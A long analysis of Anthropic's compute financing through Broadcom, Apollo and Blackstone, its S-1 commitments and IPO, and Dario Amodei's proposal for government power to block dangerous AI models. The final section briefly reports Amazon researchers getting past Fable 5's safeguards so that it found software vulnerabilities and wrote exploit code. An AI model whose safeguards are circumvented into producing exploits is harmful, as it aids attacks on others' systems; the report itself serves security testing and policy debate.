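In April, Broadcom named Anthropic in a filing about computing capacity. Its June disclosure of the financing mentioned only "a customer", although the rules allowed it to name Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors suggest that a confidentiality agreement may have prevented this, or that Broadcom was following ordinary practice. CoreWeave, for example, calls its largest customer "Customer A" in its filings. Ordinary practice seems more likely. American accounting rules require a company to report how much revenue comes from any customer that provides 10% or more of the total, but not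 to name the customer. Broadcom can hardly have been trying to hide Anthropic's identity, since it named Anthropic in the joint press release of 9 June.

Google's accounts contain even less about the deal. At the time of Cape Fear Advisors' July analysis, Google had $462.3 billion of cloud revenue under contract, including sales of TPU hardware, but did not disclose Anthropic's share. Google also owned about 14% of Anthropic and reported gains on the stake within "other income". A much smaller investor, the fund Destiny Tech100, held $100 million of Anthropic shares and identified the company by name.

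The difference comes from materiality, the principle that a company must disclose what would matter to its own investors. A $100 million holding matters a great deal to a small fund's investors, while Google can report a far larger one as part of a total.

### What Anthropic's registration statement adds

Anthropic published its own figures on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic left the total of its computing commitments blank, so reporters calculated a total themselves.

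On the day of the filing, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at $542–567 billion, while Kahn put it as high as $750 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put it at $630 billion a day later, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) put it at about $800 billion the day after that. Anthropic supplied the missing figure, $895.4 billion, on 2 November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The next amendment, on 10 November, raised it to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

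| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of further capacity for 2028–2031 |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Parekh | Commitments to each supplier, including about $161 billion of five-year TPU leases through Broadcom |
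| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same kinds of obligation, updated on 10 November |

The lowest total is partly a forecast. Global Data Center Hub reports that the $125–150 billion is an estimate that Anthropic leaves out of its table of commitments. Forlini also dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which can't be right, because Anthropic then had about $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun.

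Kahn's figure seems to include the same estimate, since $475 billion of cloud purchases, the $125.2 billion equipment lease and the estimate's upper end of $150 billion add up to almost exactly $750 billion. The two totals from Anthropic's amendments are the best guide to what it had promised to pay, because the company compiled them itself and they cover both purchases and leases. Adding the $321.4 billion of leases to these totals would probably count many of those leases twice.

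Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion it has promised, even if it doesn't use the capacity. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The rest falls due later, some of it as late as 2045.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter. That is an annual rate of $67.8 billion, slightly less than the payments due in the first twelve months. Revenue was still growing quickly, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the change mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. Long leases like the June one commit Anthropic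 to years of payments but avoid those higher prices.

Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with the registration statement, including a chip lease. In his earlier article on the exhibits, Rijo reports that the company blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements. The published lease omits the price Anthropic pays for each pod, a group of chips that work together. American securities rules allow companies to redact information that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial.

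### The $42 billion of notes

Another exhibit is an agreement, dated 31 March 2026, for Broadcom to accept $42 billion of notes in place of rent on a separate equipment lease. Anthropic can use the notes only to pay that rent, and Broadcom pays out no cash under the agreement.

Notes that Anthropic issues normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On a $1 billion note with interest added to the debt every quarter, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion after five years at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

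When Anthropic pays rent with a note, its lease liability falls by the rent settled, and its debt rises by the same amount and then grows. Broadcom would be lending directly to Anthropic, because it would receive a promise to pay later instead of cash. In the June financing, by contrast, Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults. The two arrangements could expose Broadcom to as much as $71 billion in total, though the exposures are unlikely to peak at the same time.

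The notes probably cover different racks from those in the June financing. They settle fees Anthropic owes Broadcom, whereas Anthropic owes the June rent to the vehicle, which needs cash to pay its lenders. The equipment lease is also much larger, with rent that Forlini puts at $125.2 billion before interest. The agreement took effect six days before Anthropic announced its order for capacity starting in 2027, which suggests that the two are related.

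Some doubt remains because Broadcom appears to have held the June leases before Apollo took them over, so those racks may once have been under the same contract as the others. Parekh's figure of about $161 billion for TPU leases through Broadcom exceeds $125.2 billion by about $36 billion, which is close to the size of the June financing. That would fit two separate leases, but interest of about 9% on $125.2 billion would produce a similar gap.

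The Broadcom notes may have affected Anthropic's accounts before Anthropic issued any. Parekh reports that Anthropic had an $8.8 billion expense in the first half of 2026 from changes in the value of its "note purchase agreements". Broadcom's notes can become shares, so the right to receive them probably grew more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose. Parekh doesn't say how much of the expense came from the Broadcom agreement. The expense used no cash and made up about a tenth of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year. Most of the rest of the loss came from a similar adjustment to other convertible notes.

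### One deal in several companies' accounts

Cape Fear Advisors objected in July that investors have to piece the June financing together from several companies' filings. Broadcom's report includes the backstop, Google's totals include the chip sales, and Apollo and Athene report their own interests. Anthropic had not yet published any accounts at the time, although every other party's risk depended on the company.

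They give other examples of gaps in disclosure. TeraWulf, a data-centre developer, disclosed a 20-year lease in Kentucky worth about $19 billion. It named Anthropic as the tenant but described the company that would support the rent only as "an investment-grade credit". In June, Broadcom disclosed its own support but did not name the tenant. In a later article, Cape Fear Advisors add that CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but did not mention it in its securities filings.

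The reply is that each company followed its rules, and Cape Fear Advisors agree. The deal appears in several companies' reports because several companies share it. Broadcom's shareholders need to know how much Broadcom could lose, which they can find in its report. They have less need for a list of Athene's notes.

That is a good defence of the companies, but it doesn't help anyone work out how much depends on Anthropic in total. A pension fund that owned Broadcom shares, Google shares and some of the A2 notes could read every report and still not know its combined exposure, because Google does not report Anthropic's orders separately and private lenders need not publish their contracts. The registration statement fills the largest gap by showing what Anthropic has promised to pay, although a total such as the $321.4 billion combines the June lease with many others.

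### The share offering

Anthropic completed the offering in November. On the 17th it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70–78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83, including extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. The shares had begun trading on Nasdaq a day earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts the implied valuation at about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion expected earlier.

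The public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven technology companies, including Broadcom and Google. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion from the two sales before fees, $46.9 billion more than the $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September.

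Broadcom now owns shares in Anthropic, whose rent it backs, so a default would also reduce the value of its investment. As a listed company, Anthropic must publish regular accounts, starting with an annual report due by the end of March 2027. These will show investors how much of its signed leases has moved onto its balance sheet.

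## Whether borrowing like this can be repeated at larger scale

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to pay for more than 20 GW of compute by the end of 2028. Hock Tan called the June financing the first of many, according to 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台*. That deal provides about $35 billion for a little more than 1 GW, so at that price 20 GW of equipment would cost up to $700 billion.

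Broadcom's delivery plans add up to almost the same capacity. *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资*, a Wallstreetcn article by 龙 relaying Bloomberg, reports that Broadcom plans to supply Anthropic with 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, and OpenAI with 5 GW in 2028. Adding the gigawatt from the June deal brings the total to 21 GW. The platform's target may therefore include little capacity for anyone but these two customers, and Anthropic would rent about three-quarters of the equipment.

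The bill could be lower than $700 billion. Anthropic will provide about a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, according to trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chips* (2026), and Broadcom expects that revenue to reach $115 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's share would be about $38 billion, or 22% of the $175 billion that 5 GW would cost at June's price. Broadcom receives only part of the price of a rack, but 22% still looks low, because Mizuho's analysts expected it to earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026, when only about 1 GW was due. Either much of the 5 GW will arrive after Broadcom's financial year ends in the autumn, which would not reduce the total bill, or a gigawatt of equipment is getting cheaper, which would.

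### The deals since June

Forkast reports that Blackstone was discussing a second package, of $36 billion, with investors in early August, and adds it to the June deal to get $71 billion. Forkast is probably counting the June deal twice. Bloomberg had put that deal at about $36 billion in late May, before it closed at $35 billion. Forkast also places the second package's chips in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, and at least four of the five sites that will house the June deal's racks are in New York, Texas or Louisiana.

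A possible successor to the $35 billion deal emerged later in August, when Bloomberg reported that Broadcom was in talks to raise more than $60 billion for Anthropic and other companies. SiliconANGLE, citing the same report, put the total at up to $100 billion, with $60–70 billion in senior notes and about $30 billion in junior notes.

By early October the plan had become $60 billion for Anthropic alone. On 8 October Bloomberg reported that Broadcom had begun preliminary talks about raising about $30 billion for OpenAI's chips. The two sums come to $90 billion, so Broadcom may have split the August plan by customer. Bloomberg said that no formal process had started for OpenAI and that the plan could still change.

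The Anthropic part became the $63 billion financing announced on 26 October. It has the same lease structure as the June deal, with deliveries starting in 2027. About $43.5 billion of it is senior debt, according to two people cited in *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

| Financing | Amount | Tenant | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $35 billion | Anthropic | Agreed |
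| August plan | $60–100 billion | Anthropic and others | Talks, apparently split in October |
| October | $63 billion | Anthropic | Agreed |
| October talks | About $30 billion | OpenAI | Preliminary |

The October deal nearly failed. 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* cites a Wall Street Journal account that some banks considered withdrawing because interest rates had risen and they thought the pay was too low for the risk. Tan negotiated with bank executives over the final weekend and agreed to a higher interest rate and a stronger promise to cover losses.

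Under that promise, Broadcom pays the difference between 72.5% of the unpaid lease amount and the racks' sale price. If $40 billion is unpaid and the racks sell for $20 billion, Broadcom owes $9 billion. The percentage seems chosen to match the senior debt, since 72.5% of $60 billion is exactly $43.5 billion.

The two completed agreements total $98 billion, enough for about 2.8 GW at June's price. Reaching 20 GW would take about $600 billion more, or nearly ten more deals the size of October's. Broadcom and its partners would have to complete one about every twelve weeks until the end of 2028, whereas the first two were twenty weeks apart.

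### Why Epoch AI expects the money to be available

Epoch AI argued in August that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute at the leading AI developers. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and investors have since committed almost $50 billion of debt to it.
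2. Much of that debt came together before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so investors were willing to lend against expected growth.
3. Investors will lend on the strength of long-term leases if an established supplier takes part of the risk, and suppliers have a reason to do so because they profit from the sales.
4. The developers' revenue is growing fast, which lets them sign larger leases and makes lenders more confident.
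5. The first deals give later lenders standard contracts, market prices and a record of payments, so later deals can be larger and cheaper.

Epoch AI limits the conclusion to the near term, and the fourth and fifth premises depend on revenue continuing to grow and the first deals performing well. Two weeks later, Yu (2026) was less optimistic in *Broadcom's debt push signals AI compute is becoming Wall Street asset class*, describing finance as a second bottleneck alongside chip supply. The two views differ less than they seem to, because money can be hard to arrange even if something else runs out first.

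### The five data centres

The $50 billion in the first premise includes $34.5 billion for the June racks and $15.2 billion for the buildings that will hold them. Epoch AI treats the buildings as separate evidence because different developers borrowed the money for each site. In the table below, capacity is the power available to computing equipment, and the last column shows each site's debt divided by its capacity.

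| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
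| All five | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

At the average of $10.6 million per megawatt, buildings for 20 GW would need about $210 billion of debt, which would bring the total for chips and buildings to roughly $900 billion. The buildings may cost more than $210 billion, because developers can also put in their own money.

The five loans involve separate developers, but they are not fully independent because Fluidstack is the tenant at every site. It is also a partner in the ventures behind Abernathy and Meridian Arc, which owe $7 billion between them. If Fluidstack failed, those two sites would lose both their tenant and one of their backers, so Google's support for the rent matters most there.

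At Lake Mariner in New York State, for example, TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion before construction began, and TeraWulf promised to pay whatever else is needed to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it, under a ten-year lease with two options to extend by five years, and that rent repays the lenders.

Google's promise to support the rent takes effect only when the lease on each building begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work. At 7.75%, interest on the whole loan is about $248 million a year, so a long delay would be expensive even if Google and Anthropic remained financially sound. The lenders' acceptance of that risk is better evidence for Epoch AI's view than their willingness to lend for the period Google protects.

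The building lease lasts ten years, twice as long as the lease on the racks. If the first racks start running in late 2026, their lease will end in 2031, but Fluidstack will owe rent on the building until about 2036. After the rack lease ends, someone must either keep using five-year-old chips or pay for new ones. If the racks are obsolete and no one can finance replacements, Fluidstack will owe rent on a building that earns little, and Google may have to step in.

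Replacing the racks would take a second round of borrowing just to maintain capacity. For 20 GW, that could mean borrowing another $700 billion in the early 2030s at the June deal's price. Newer chips would do far more computing per dollar, and the first loans should be mostly repaid by then. But lenders who treat the June deal as a one-time purchase for a new building are underestimating how often the industry will need to borrow again.

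### How much the lending depends on suppliers

The second premise is weaker than it looks. The June racks account for about 70% of the debt in the case study. The first reports of their financing appeared in May, and by then Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. Investors in that debt had already heard about the growth, even if they had not seen the accounts. Only the building loans could have shown clearly whether investors would lend before revenue jumped, but Google supported the rent on those.

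Suppliers backed 91% of the borrowing. Broadcom backed $30 billion of the June notes, and Google supported the rent behind the $15.2 billion of building loans. The remaining 9%, the $4.5 billion of B notes, is a small sample for predicting hundreds of billions of dollars of lending.

Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said on its September earnings call that the company was helping two leading AI laboratories "bridge the gap between their current cash flow" and their upfront investments, SiliconANGLE reports. Nvidia is doing something similar for its own customers. trend.at cites media reports that it was discussing a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI.

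October's deal supports Epoch AI's argument better than June's does. If Broadcom backs $43.5 billion of the $63 billion, up to $19.5 billion is unbacked, more than four times the amount in June. The unbacked share rose from 13% of the debt in June to as much as 31% of the financing in October. By then Anthropic was much larger and about to sell shares, which would bring in new money to absorb losses before the lenders did.

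However, Blackstone, which had helped to found the platform, took on much of that risk by committing $9 billion, about half of the junior debt. Its willingness to invest more is a good sign, but new investors willing to take junior debt would be stronger evidence that borrowing like this can be repeated at larger scale.

### How much depends on Anthropic's growth

In the earlier illustration, rent on the June racks came to about $8.2 billion a year. At the same price, rent on the 16 GW planned for Anthropic would be up to $131 billion a year, excluding buildings and electricity. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion. To keep rack rent to no more than half of revenue, Anthropic would need about $262 billion a year, almost four times as much.

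That is possible for a company whose revenue in that quarter exceeded its revenue in the previous two combined. But the prices it can charge matter as much as the number of customers. Peterson (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analysis for the investment research firm 22V Research, calculates that Anthropic would earn $45 billion with 2 GW in 2026 if its equipment were busy 60% of the time and it sold half of that work to customers at $1.75 per million tokens. With 7 GW and a price of $1.00, it could earn more than $200 billion.

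The $200 billion figure depends on better chips. With 3.5 times the capacity and a price cut to $1.00, revenue would only double, from $45 billion to $90 billion. To reach $200 billion, each gigawatt would also have to produce about 2.2 times as many tokens as in 2026. Peterson estimates that recent deals for capacity on Nvidia's newest systems cost about $16 million per megawatt a year, or $112 billion a year for 7 GW. At that cost, Anthropic would make a comfortable profit on the capacity if revenue were $200 billion, but a heavy loss if it were $90 billion.

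The estimate for 2026 has already proved cautious. Anthropic took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months, so it will pass $50 billion for the year if the fourth quarter just matches the third. New chips also usually produce many more tokens for the same power. But that efficiency is a problem for lenders because it makes Anthropic's older racks less competitive. If each new gigawatt does more than twice the work, rivals can cut their prices, and the June racks must compete at those prices while their rent stays the same.

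Peterson reports that before the share sale, investor clients also worried about what would happen if an AI model caused a large cyberattack and the government responded by restricting or stopping development. This could reduce Anthropic's revenue even if customers still wanted its models, and the leases would remain in force.

### How much one tenant's lenders can hold

Lenders usually limit how much they will risk on any one company. If an insurer the size of Athene, which has $387 billion of investments, put at most 2% of them into debt that depends on Anthropic, it could hold up to $7.7 billion of that debt. Equipment for Anthropic's 16 GW would cost up to $560 billion, and financing that full amount would take more than seventy such investors.

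Repaying the earlier loans would make room for some new lending, but not much by the end of 2028, because 15 of the planned 21 GW arrive that year. On the repayment schedule used earlier, more than $600 billion of a total $735 billion would still be outstanding. Lenders can also treat senior notes as a risk on Broadcom instead of Anthropic, which roughly gives them a second limit, set by how much Broadcom risk they want to hold.

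The market for AI debt showed signs of strain in October. Bloomberg counted more than $455 billion of AI-related financing worldwide that year, and investment managers were becoming less willing to add to their holdings, as 董 reports. Some banks had sold AI loans at a discount to make room for new ones. Morgan Stanley was struggling to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by Lambda, even after roughly doubling the yield. The bond sale was less than 1% of the size of the June deal, although Lambda is much less creditworthy than Broadcom.

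Accounts also differ on whether Apollo has finished selling the June debt. The Wall Street Journal reported in late October that Apollo had yet to sell some of it to other investors, while Apollo's spokesperson said the distribution was complete. If the newspaper is right, Apollo still had debt from the first deal on its books when the second deal needed buyers.

The banks behind the October deal hope to find a larger group of lenders. They plan to sell about $21 billion of their senior loans, roughly half, as investment-grade bonds, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027, and keep the rest. Pension funds, insurers and bond funds that never invest in private credit can buy such bonds. If the sale goes well, the platform will have access to a much larger market than the one Apollo used in June.

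If interest rates rise before then, the banks could lose money, because they have already promised a maximum rate on the loans. A rise of one percentage point would reduce the price of five-year bonds repaid in instalments by nearly 3%, or about $0.6 billion on $21 billion. Three large banks can absorb that loss easily, but they might charge more for the next deal, or keep the loans and have less room to make new ones.

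Epoch AI expects later deals to become larger and cheaper. The second deal was larger, but Tan had to raise the interest rate to complete it. General interest rates had also risen, so the higher rate doesn't prove that lenders had lost confidence in Anthropic. A payment record is supposed to make borrowing cheaper, but four months was too short for the June racks to build up much of one. The next few deals will also come before lenders have seen how the leases perform over several years, and the platform must do most of its borrowing without that evidence.

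### How much Broadcom could end up backing

Broadcom's support for the two deals is capped at a combined total of about $72.5 billion. It has also agreed to accept $42 billion of Anthropic notes, which would bring the total to $114.5 billion if all these commitments peaked at the same time. Operating profit from Broadcom's software division could cover the June backstop in about 15 months, but would take more than three years to cover the backstops on both deals.

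If Broadcom backed 69% of a $700 billion programme, the same share as in the October deal, its promises would total about $480 billion. An unattributed estimate puts the backstops at up to $370 billion, and the losses at $42 billion if every customer defaulted or $10.5 billion if 25% did. The estimate is useful mainly for the assumptions behind its numbers.

A loss of $42 billion on the $370 billion that Broadcom backs means that selling the racks would recover almost 89% of that amount. If the financing had the same proportions as the June deal and the default came after two years, this would require the racks to lose about 31% of their value each year. That rate is within the range that Wing VC's figures imply for distressed sales of GPUs. At 35% a year Broadcom's loss would roughly double, to about $80 billion, and at 50% it would be nearly $200 billion.

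The estimate also assumes that the racks' resale price doesn't depend on how many customers default, which is why its $10.5 billion loss in the milder case is exactly a quarter of the $42 billion loss if every customer defaults. But if every customer defaulted, 20 GW of similar racks would come onto the market in a slump, with few companies left to buy them. The loss would probably be far more than four times as large as in the milder case.

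Rating agencies have so far shown little concern about Broadcom itself. *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* (Miller, 2026) reports that S&P kept the company's rating at A- after the June financing. Moody's described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies. But the platform's timetable requires Broadcom to do several such deals in a short time to meet the laboratories' needs, and KSL reports that Moody's warned this would increase the risk.

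A lower rating for Broadcom would affect its next deal, and could also reduce the price of the senior notes already sold and force insurers to hold more capital against them. Each new backstop therefore adds a little risk for investors who relied on the earlier ones.

A 25% default rate isn't very realistic either, because there are two main customers. Anthropic would rent about three-quarters of the planned equipment, so its failure alone would cost Broadcom roughly $32 billion under the estimate's resale assumptions, three times the loss at a 25% default rate.

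## Amodei's call for power to block AI models, and whether the borrowing conflicts with it

On 10 June 2026, a day after the companies announced the financing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law giving the American government the power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous AI model. His proposal, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, could take some of Anthropic's models off the market, and the company can pay five years of rent only if it can keep selling access to its models.

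There is no evidence that Anthropic coordinated the essay with the financing. In the essay, Amodei mentions neither the chips nor the lenders. Both the essay and the financing also took time to prepare, since the lenders had been discussing the deal since early May and Anthropic published the essay alongside a detailed legislative framework. The same week, Anthropic also released two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, and the government restricted both on 12 June.

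### What Amodei proposed

Amodei compares frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would have to test the largest models for four risks:

- helping people carry out cyberattacks
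- helping people make biological weapons
- loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside human control
- automated AI research that could make the other three risks grow faster

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model only because of these risks, and there would be protection against political favouritism. He adds that AI may later become dangerous enough to need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear materials.

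The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. If the June financing paid for 500,000 TPUs and each performed a million billion useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁵ in about five and a half hours. The threshold would therefore cover practically any large model that Anthropic trains, but it doesn't limit how many chips the company can use.

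The framework would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer tests its models for the four risks, publishes the results and issues a full risk report at least every six months.
2. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer reads the unredacted report, examines the most capable models and publishes its own opinion.
3. A government agency checks that the developer has done all this, that the evaluator was independent and had enough access, and whether anyone found a significant risk of catastrophe.
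4. If there is a violation, the agency can seek fines or a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrects it. In extreme cases it can seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic is more cautious in the framework than Amodei is in the essay. It lists the power to block models under "possible approaches" and suggests that lawmakers could start with a lighter measure. They could also make the agency go to court for every remedy, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

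The timing of the tests differs too. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026) describes an independent investigation of every model above the threshold before its launch. Under the framework, however, the evaluator reviews the developer's periodic reports, and the developer doesn't have to publish a new model's test results until it releases the model. A dangerous model could therefore be on sale before any outsider had reported on it.

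Amodei previously preferred transparency rules, under which developers publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could have forced companies to do pointless work while missing the real dangers. He had seen this with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up most of the effort. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, proved good enough at finding software flaws to threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

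President Trump had signed a much milder measure on 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under that order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance for AI models.

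OpenAI published its own proposal at about the same time. It includes an evaluator that cannot block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as a sharp difference from Anthropic's framework.

### Does the borrowing contradict the essay?

A critic could argue that Amodei should not warn about dangerous AI while his company rents more than a gigawatt of chips to build it:

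1. The June financing gives Anthropic more capacity to train models.
2. More training brings the capabilities that Amodei fears sooner.
3. Someone who fears those capabilities should not bring them closer before the government has the power to block dangerous models.

It would follow that Anthropic should have waited for the law before it signed the lease.

Anthropic has not published how it divides its compute between training and serving customers. It can't use all its chips for training, because customers' payments have to cover the rent. But the critic needs to show only that Anthropic will train more with the extra gigawatt than without it. That is very likely, because even if the June racks only served customers, they would free other chips for training and earn money to rent more.

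Anthropic's business plan strengthens the critic's case. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the core of the plan as AI that improves AI and writes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Automated AI research is also one of the four risks for which Amodei wants compulsory tests.

Amodei's essay implies that more compute brings powerful AI closer. He writes that AI's general abilities grow with computing power, and that another year or two of the same trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

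Amodei could reply that someone else would have used the chips. Manufacturers could make only a limited number in 2026, and Google and Meta also wanted TPUs. If other companies would have taken 80% of the racks, Anthropic's order added only about a fifth of a gigawatt to the industry's total. This argument is good for one year's supply but weaker over several years, because manufacturers expand when they have firm orders. If Anthropic rents about three-quarters of the platform's planned 20 GW, it will affect how many chips are made as well as who gets them.

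The critic's weakest step is the claim that Anthropic should wait for a law. Amodei wants AI development to continue because he expects large benefits in medicine and wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, which could use powerful AI for war and repression. If he thinks rivals would carry on without Anthropic, he can consistently ask for rules that bind everyone while continuing to compete. A factory owner can support a pollution limit for all factories without first closing their own. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

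The view is also convenient for a company that wants more chips. The reasoning makes Amodei's position coherent, but doesn't show that it is safe. Every developer can use the same reasoning, and if they all do, they could all build dangerous models before the law exists.

Amodei's proposed law would not have prevented the June financing. Anthropic could still have leased the racks and trained models on them, and it would have faced a ban only after a violation. Amodei is therefore not asking the government to forbid something his own company is doing. However, his proposal does little to address the critic's worry about automated research. A developer can do that research with a model it never sells. The framework would require it to report the risks of using models internally, but Anthropic does not make clear whether the agency could stop such use.

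The borrowing creates a more practical conflict because Anthropic owes its rent whether or not it can sell its newest model. The higher its fixed costs, the more Anthropic loses each week a release is delayed, and the more reason it has to dispute a bad test result or release a model it has doubts about.

Anthropic has some protection against that pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to its registration statement, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can also choose most of the board. These arrangements let Anthropic give up profit for safety, but they don't reduce what it owes the vehicle.

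Raising money can also affect how a company describes its dangers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned share buyers its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz thinks the registration statement plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If investors and landlords are pushing a developer to keep selling, that is a reason to want an outside authority that can stop the developer. The borrowing therefore strengthens the case for Amodei's proposed law, but makes it less certain that Anthropic would act as cautiously without one.

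### Would the rules protect Anthropic from competition?

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, soon told SiliconANGLE that the proposal had "the foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market", though he admitted this would be hard to prove.

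The economic argument is that tests, audits and reports cost a large company about as much as a small one, so they take a bigger share of the small company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million of revenue would spend 4% of it, while Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its annualized revenue from the third quarter of 2026.

The thresholds address much of this, because they would exempt a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget, however capable its model. The burden would fall on medium-sized challengers that had just become large enough to be covered. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, $20 million is a nuisance but unlikely to threaten its survival. Chips are a much bigger obstacle. A challenger that wanted to match the June financing would first have to find a supplier willing to back $30 billion of debt.

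Delays could matter more than costs. If an agency banned a rival's new model, Anthropic's existing models would face less competition. But the leading developer is often the first to build a model with a dangerous ability, so it may also be the first to face a ban. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns investors that tighter rules in Western countries could help competitors elsewhere grow faster. That risk is real, but companies list almost every imaginable risk in documents for investors, so the warning is weak evidence of Amodei's motives.

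Some details of the framework are also odd choices for a company that wants shelter from competition or lawsuits. Developers that complied could still be sued, and states could keep their own AI laws unless Congress passed a strict federal one. Anthropic also suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, which would stop rich developers from choosing the most lenient. Amodei may still have commercial motives, but the better test of the proposal is whether the thresholds and evaluators would work, which does not depend on his motives.

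### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two days after the essay appeared, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive security work.

The letter required a licence before any foreign nationals could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check the nationality of its users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the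 government had not published the order.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had prompted the dispute by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same exploit code.

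The administration was more concerned with Anthropic's conduct than with that comparison. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Dozens of security executives defended Anthropic in an open letter, arguing that any model good at writing secure code can find such flaws.

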